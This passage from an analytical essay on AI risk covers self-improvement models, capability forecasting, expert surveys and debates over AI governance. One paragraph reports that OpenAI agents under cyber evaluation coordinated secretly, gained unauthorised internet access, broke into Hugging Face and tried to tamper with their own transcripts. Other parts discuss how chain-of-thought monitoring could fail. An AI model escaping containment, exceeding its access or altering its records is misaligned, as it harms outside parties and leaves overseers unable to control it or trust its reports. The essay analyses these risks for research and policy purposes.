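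Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to $A$. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, the growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to

$$A^{\lambda - \beta},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort helps and $\beta$ how fast ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

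Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of $r$ for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. With the averages of those estimates, $\lambda - \beta$ is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half.

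It is easy to read too much into this calculation. Two of the three 90% intervals for $r$ extend well below 1. The estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have required larger computers. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Chan and colleagues discuss these limitations and acknowledge that they lack direct evidence on another possible source of delay, the three months or more that a large training run can take.

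Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They find that it is not. Their condition multiplies three quantities: the return on research effort, the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the increase in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms. The product has to exceed 1. They set the first at about 1 and the third at 6.5, which leaves

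$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad x > 0.15.$$

Here $x$ is roughly the proportional gain in research productivity for each additional point that models score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this gain is about 9%, below the required threshold of 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point when compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

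These conclusions are more compatible than they sound. Chan and colleagues mainly analyse what would follow from full automation, and they agree that current gains fall short of the threshold. The two groups differ in how much weight they give to a future that neither can measure.

METR then published a report on 5 November, after 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports its best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement,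 another name for the loop.)

The evidence behind that 80% is mostly secret. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR found most useful, and that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations: the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Staff estimates that the newest model made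 them 12 times as productive came from informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

A doubled pace also does not prove a self-sustaining loop, because a one-time productivity gain could have the same effect. Direct tests of AI models as researchers have given more modest results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already heavily optimised. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. By then, each 1% gain took people roughly $2,500 of labour. Two older models made no real progress.

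Such results matter because the tasks AI can't yet do limit how much it can speed up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can perform from how efficiently it performs them. Making AI more efficient at the tasks it already does helps less and less, because the pace increasingly depends on the tasks left to humans. A lasting acceleration would require AI to take over more kinds of task, including the judgment-heavy ones on which METR found models weak.

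### Deployment and defences that do not exist yet

Predicting abilities correctly would still not settle how much harm they do. For misuse, expected harm is roughly

$$\text{attempts} \times \text{chance that an attempt succeeds} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

A capability evaluation is mainly evidence about the middle term, attackers' chance of success, and only against the defences the evaluators set up. If a later model triples that chance while better defences cut it by two thirds, it stays the same. If the defences arrive a year after the model, the danger is greater during that year.

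Chan and colleagues expect this race to go differently in different fields. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, although human procedures may slow the defenders down. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient. Timing also matters, because a model that is capable in biology might arrive before developers have safeguards good enough to prevent its misuse.

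How widely an ability spreads depends on business decisions as much as on science. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by four months. If that gap persists, defenders have about four months before abilities protected by a developer's filters and account checks become available without them. If companies stop releasing powerful models openly, defenders will have longer. Tests of current models cannot show which will happen.

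### Safety methods on stronger models

Developers can test their safety methods only on models they have, and a method may depend on a weakness that later models lack. The clearest example is monitoring a model's written reasoning, which works best when the model cannot do a long task without writing down its steps. The study that found a three-minute limit for GPT-5.5 without written reasoning also found that this limit has doubled about every year since 2019. At that rate, it would reach an hour in a little over four years. A new kind of model that reasons internally could reach an hour sooner, and developers would then lose a safety method even if they had tested it correctly.

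In July 2026 OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents through cyber evaluations and intended to keep them isolated from one another. But Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Weaker agents might have stayed inside the same test environment only because they couldn't find a way out, so their good behaviour would have been poor evidence that the environment was secure.

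Human oversight could also weaken as AI takes over research. People who no longer do the work have fewer chances to notice a problem, and eventually less expertise to fix it. Developers may use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A flawed system that helped to build its successor could pass the flaw on. Chan and colleagues say AI could also speed up safety research, in which case safety methods might improve as fast as the models do. Tests on weaker models can't show which will happen first.

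### How predictable the next model is

Against all this, broad measures of progress have been fairly steady. The Epoch index is the best known. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind it, which gives each model $m$ a capability score $C_m$ and each test $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale. The expected result is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Because tests overlap in the models that have taken them, the scale can continue after any one test becomes too easy.

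On this scale the frontier advanced by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the trend line gives a further 1.8 units in three years, about twice the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. (Epoch's published index uses larger numbers for the same kind of score.) Cunningham and colleagues report that capability on the index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, across many orders of magnitude. Marcus points out that Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed people when METR added it to its chart, was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index.

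Such trends are more useful for predicting the next model than the one after it. Starting again from 16 hours, a four-month doubling time gives a horizon of 32 hours after four months, and a seven-month doubling time gives about 24. The difference hardly matters at that point, but after two years the faster rate gives a horizon about six times as long. The next model will also probably use methods and tools that developers already have, and they can test some of these today in unreleased models.

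Progress looks steady partly because the public can see only some of the models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos. He thinks that argument fails once the company's internal models are included. The trend also continued after October 2024 because reasoning models arrived, and extending it assumes that developers will keep finding improvements of that size.

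Like a smooth loss curve, a steady index is an average, so it does not show when a model will first complete a particular dangerous task. The UK AI Security Institute's prediction about its Zero Energy range was wrong, even though it covered only the next few months and came from the specialists who had designed the range.

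## How far experts disagree about later models, and why

Experts who estimate the danger of later generations have to fill these gaps with judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high probabilities. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the result as either one in twenty or one in six.

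Kauk also asked 241 language models the question, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers probably reflect what people have written, including earlier surveys. Anyone who asks a chatbot about the risk may therefore get the false impression that researchers agree.

### Surveys of published researchers

The 2023 answers come from a survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016. The group's next survey came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

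The doubled median makes the change look bigger than it was. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median would have fallen below 10% if two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%. In 2023, about 40% had given at least 10%. Opinion seems to have moved by about 11 percentage points on that measure and by about two points in the mean. The researchers answered in December 2024, more than a year before developers released the models that AISI tested in 2026.

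Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and worried researchers may be keener to answer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered how much this could matter in a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers are $r$ times as likely to reply as others, and a share $o$ of the replies come from worried researchers, their share of everyone invited is

$$s = \frac{o}{o + r(1-o)}.$$

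With $r = 3$, the 40% from 2023 falls to about 18%, and the newer 51% to about 26%. So even with a bias this strong, the newer figure implies that about a quarter of the field gives extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but it could not compare the opinions of those who answered with the opinions of those who didn't. The sample probably also has too few researchers from frontier companies, which publish less than they used to, and it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the result.

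The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asks others the same question about every occupation. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later. The table gives the years by which researchers collectively saw a 50% chance of each. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 answers, from 352 researchers, as 45 years away for tasks and 122 for occupations.

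| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts does not know why the difference is so large. Perhaps people see a job as more than its tasks, or think of law and custom when they hear the word "occupation". A government that plans around 2042 is relying on a choice of wording that shifts the date by half a century. The individual dates also depend partly on analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a curve to the few points each person gives and then decide how to combine the curves.

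Critics also object to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues against the framing of the 2023 question, and there is some evidence that prompting affects the answers. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

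### Panels of experts and forecasters

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run in late 2025, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and answer again. Over three rounds, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, each giving probabilities only for risks in their own area of expertise. For 18 of the 24, the average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10%, assuming that governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, just above 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

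These percentages depend heavily on what counts as catastrophic. The experts were asked to include any outcome with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricanes Katrina and Harvey each did more than $100 billion in damage, so an outcome could qualify without coming close to extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a far stricter definition, around 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The highest Delphi figure is at least 60 times as large as those estimates. Some of the difference must come from the definition and some from the choice of people, but separating the two would require asking both groups the same question.

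It would also be a mistake to add the 18 risks together. If they were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

If the risks all referred to the same few disasters, the chance of at least one occurring could be little more than 21.5%, the estimate for the most likely risk. The experts never estimated this combined probability. The risks clearly overlap, since an AI model that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

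The panel included people whose job is to manage AI risk, such as staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who choose that work probably think the risk is higher than other experts do. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, states that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Applying that standard here relies heavily on the panel's estimates, which the researchers say summarise belief and are not calibrated against real frequencies.

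In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It used a demanding definition, under which AI has to beat a professional in the top tenth of their field in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute reported in June that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

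A few months later, 22.3% of the 103 researchers in another survey, by the publication Cybernews, said that AGI already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, gives its definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The gap between "already here" and "2050" partly reflects real disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it probably comes from different definitions of AGI.

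The institute has also asked about catastrophe, which it defined in its spring 2026 question as AI causing the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Its question, the Delphi question and the AI Impacts question concern three different events. The AI Impacts question has no deadline, so an answer of 10% could mean 10% by 2030 or 10% over the next thousand years.

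Individual estimates in the press can be even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thinks governments will probably act, his overall estimate could be well below Irving's.

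### An attempt to talk it through

Surveys can show that people disagree, but not whether they would still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to identify exactly where they disagree. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about one. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, argued online and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

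The main question was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people survive under machine control would not count as an existential catastrophe, but it would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey.

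From the start to the end, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The estimates were still more than a hundredfold apart, and many participants said that their changes had nothing to do with the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have caused the disagreement.

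The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

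It may seem odd that such an important result would do so little. Someone's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

$$P(C) = P(Q)\,P(C \mid Q) + P(\text{not } Q)\,P(C \mid \text{not } Q),$$

where $C$ is the catastrophe and $Q$ is a "yes" to the question. The institute gives an example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of "yes". That answer would raise the estimate to 3.37%, while "no" would lower it to 0.41%. For this sceptic the result is big news, because a "yes" more than triples the perceived risk. But 3.37% is still only about a sixth of the worried group's final estimate, and a worrying result would probably raise the worried group's estimate too. The same evidence can change both sides' minds considerably without bringing them together.

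The sceptics and the worried group were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The institute asked how likely it was that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or push people's own ratings of their well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Many sceptics apparently did not expect advanced AI to be safe in the long run, and mainly doubted that it would kill nearly everyone this century. Because the question covered both a longer period and more outcomes, it isn't possible to tell which difference accounts for more of the agreement.

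The collaboration had only 22 participants, and the institute picked them because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is weak evidence of how far AI researchers in general disagree. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the worried experts. The project also predates the agents and incidents of 2026. Still, it is good evidence that well-informed people can spend weeks on this question and barely change their minds.

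Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts who were least worried were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

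Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. That might help, but people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it, so their unfamiliarity could be a result of their view rather than its cause. The sceptics in the collaboration knew the arguments and remained unconvinced, so ignorance can't explain their disagreement, though it may explain some of the disagreement among AI researchers at large. Still, 78% of Field's respondents agreed with the more modest statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

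### What the disagreement is about

New test results are most useful in disputes about the speed of progress, because forecasts about next year's models can be checked next year. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough. Some forecasts of fast progress have already held up fairly well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its forecasting exercise for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores and underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, 12 years earlier than that of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey.

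A good record of forecasting benchmark results is much weaker evidence that someone can forecast danger. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that three-quarters of the 2025 forecasters gave a chance above 10% that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. They could be right about the pace of AI but wrong about the danger, because the harm also depends on whether people can control the systems.

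Tests of developers' control over a model can give stronger evidence against their methods than for them. An escape from a secure test environment shows that the methods failed, but if the model stays contained, that shows only that they worked on that model, and experts who expect trouble expect it from stronger ones. Experts in Field's "tool" cluster could reasonably change their minds after a run of failures, and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was at least one. It's harder to say what finding should reassure the "agent" cluster, but perhaps it would be a safety method that kept working over several generations of models, or a theory that correctly predicted when methods would fail.

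Experts also disagree about how much practical obstacles would hinder an AI system, and how well society would respond. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing an engineered virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, says the attempt would more likely fail, because the steps have to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Laboratory trials with human participants could narrow this dispute. But testing a model can't show how quickly governments would react, companies would repair their software or laboratories would screen their orders. People learn that mostly from real incidents. The worried participants who lowered their estimates after GPT-4 were responding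 to this kind of evidence.

Experts also disagree about the burden of proof. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the death of everyone on Earth the most likely outcome. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the same article that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. This disagreement stems from different starting assumptions, which the collaboration also found. Its sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the history of intelligent species, in which the arrival of humans often meant extinction for large animals. When evidence is thin, experts' conclusions depend mostly on their starting assumptions, and no capability evaluation can show which assumption is right.

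People with the same estimates may still want different things, because they place different values on AI's benefits, on people alive now and on generations who might never be born. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% of researchers were most optimistic about a faster global pace of development over the next five years, 34% about a slower one and 29% about the current one. Support for slowing down may have grown since. Nearly 40% favoured it in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. The three surveys asked different questions, so the apparent rise may be partly due to wording. In the 2024 survey, 72% of the researchers wanted more work on AI safety, so people who disagree about the speed of development can still agree on some measures.

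### Whether the probabilities are usable

When careful people reach estimates as far apart as 0.12% and 20%, governments might do better to ignore both. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction from which to calculate a rate, and no theory of AI is as well tested as the one astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, which Kapoor and Narayanan think looks more rigorous than it is when expressed as a number. Some experts who worry about AI partly agree. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable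 estimate" but said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting such rare events. A small calculation shows how bad the problem is. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the lower estimate by a factor of only

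$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{10} \approx 1.09.$$

A decade of observation would barely distinguish two forecasts of extinction risk that differ tenfold. A forecaster's record on elections or benchmarks is easier to check, but it may not show how accurately they forecast extinction risk.

Their last argument, about legitimacy, is that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

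The usual reply is that a government that does nothing is also assuming a probability. Under the break-even rule, a measure that is certain to work is worth taking when $p > C/L$, where $p$ is the probability of the loss, $C$ is the cost of the measure and $L$ is the size of the loss. A government that rejects such a measure when it costs a thousandth of the loss is therefore acting as if the probability were below 0.1%. It may never have stated that figure, but it has no better evidence for it than others have for 10%.

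This argument seems right, and if so, inaction is not a neutral default. But it does not show that any particular survey figure is accurate, or that a given treaty would work. A government might also reject the measure because it objects to weighing liberties against speculative losses at all, in which case it is not assuming any probability. Kapoor and Narayanan want policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, so they are not recommending inaction.

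Whether the two sides of the collaboration would disagree about a measure depends on its cost. Both could support one that costs a ten-thousandth of the loss, since even the sceptics' median of 0.12% is above the break-even point of 0.01%. If the measure costs a hundredth of the loss, the break-even point rises to 1%, which the worried group's median easily exceeds but the sceptics' does not reach. Some sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring, and one wrote that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk". The survey estimates may therefore be good enough to justify cheap measures but far too uncertain to decide on expensive ones.

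For an expensive measure, a government would also need to know how much it lowers the risk. If $p_0$ is the probability of catastrophe without it and $p_1$ the probability with it, the condition becomes

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L > C.$$

Most surveys ask for a single probability and leave respondents to guess what governments will do. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts against AI risks, and under that assumption the average probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. The researchers deliberately left those efforts vague. One expert may have imagined better testing by companies and another a system of licences, so the fall can't be attributed to any particular rule that states might negotiate.

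## The case for gathering evidence before binding states

If expert estimates can justify light measures but not burdensome ones, states could take the light ones now and leave binding limits until the science improves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who reject extinction probabilities as a guide to policy, give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control.

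### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and adopting those products. A method can improve suddenly, but organisations still have to change how they work. Electric power did little for factoryproductivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines.

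Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and hospitals have good reason to be careful with new prediction tools. A tool the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data partly revealed which patients had sepsis.

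The essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now old, but in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan could still point to average economic growth and US unemployment below 5%. If they are right about adoption, governments will see most economic effects coming and can respond as the evidence arrives.

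This argument is much weaker for misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new model. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Narayanan has accepted part of this. In his published talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from AI systems that improve themselves. METR has found that Anthropic's own AI probably explains most of the company's recent speed-up, which makes that exception more important than it was in 2025.

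### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is actually zero and further research could settle the question. The asteroid YR4 was an example in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and more measurements showed which. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet, so more observation won't remove much of the uncertainty.

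They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, the most speculative AI risk. They argue that a system will have to work reliably on less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage. They treat the problem of systems that hide their aims as an engineering one, and say better AI will also help people detect such systems.

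The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 poses a problem for this argument, because OpenAI's agents reached systems they had no permission to use. Supporters could reply that people discovered the break-in and responded, which is how institutions normally learn. That reply is fair for a failure of this size, but less reassuring about one that people could not recover from.

The asteroid example doesn't show that governments should wait, either. Astronomers could expect better measurements years before 2032, but AI researchers don't know when better evidence will come, and the uncertainty might last until after the harm has occurred.

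Even if the argument succeeds for future dangers, it does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes, as a review on the legal site Jotwell notes.

### Restriction and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor most oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences to build models, bans on releasing them openly, and export controls on chips. They expect such limits to leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Many products would then depend on the same few models, so one flaw could expose all of them, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' staff would have the access that safety research requires.

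They also think the limits would be brittle. If a government's main defence is that attackers can't get a powerful model, a single theft or a cheaper training method could remove that defence. They prefer to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, by spreading defences across society.

Some arithmetic shows the appeal. Suppose one barrier stops 95% of attacks, while an alternative system has three independent barriers that each stop 70%. The single barrier lets through 5% of attacks, and the three together let through

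$$0.3^3 = 2.7\%.$$

If one barrier fails completely, the first system lets everything through and the second lets through 9%. But a limit on access could be one of the three barriers. The calculation supports adding other defences, and it counts against restricting access only if the restriction weakens them.

Limiting a model's cyber capabilities sometimes hinders defenders. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself in July and had to use Chinese ones. The Trump administration had made the companies limit their models' cyber capabilities as a condition of release. This is only one case, and giving trusted defenders access might have avoided the problem.

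For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic genetic material, tracking dangerous supplies and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. In cybersecurity, they propose extending AI-assisted testing to schools, hospitals and power grids. They point out that automatic tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders adopted them too. They expect some difficulty during the change and accept that limits on access might help in the short run.

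Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing. Controlling those weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and the controls were enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no similar physical bottleneck, but training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies make. Their better argument is that rivals and open models catch up within months, so controlling chips only gains a few months. Those months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair their systems.

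### The cost of a mistaken treaty

Rules written too early can also preserve a mistaken picture of the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of laws that label a whole field, such as insurance, "high-risk". An insurer might use AI to decide claims, but it might also use AI only to turn scanned forms into text, which is fairly harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing regulation in general and do not oppose all of it, but the problem would be worse for a treaty.

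Suppose states limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and set the limit just below what a dangerous ability currently requires. If better methods cut that requirement to a third each year, then after three years a developer could produce the same ability with

$$\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{27}$$

of the original computing power, well inside the limit. The treaty would still restrict large models, including harmless ones, while permitting the thing it was meant to prevent. Developers' shift towards post-training and longer reasoning would cause similar trouble, since a limit on initial training does not cover them.

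A government can correct its own mistakes fairly directly. The United States once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. To correct a treaty, a state would have to persuade the other parties or withdraw, and withdrawing could make the others unwilling to comply. Diplomats who had spent years negotiating the wrong limit might also struggle to bring governments back to negotiate a new one.

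This is a good argument against fixed technical limits, but a much weaker one against a treaty that only requires states to report incidents, because a badly chosen definition would create some extra paperwork and could still produce useful information.

### The American objections

The US administration objects to almost all international rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he argues that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches incumbent companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He cites nuclear power as a technology that fear kept from delivering abundance, and wants each country to govern AI according to its own needs.

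President Donald Trump has mostly based his argument on competition with China. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown in September, he replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Two weeks later he said that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and should not combine efforts with it (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*).

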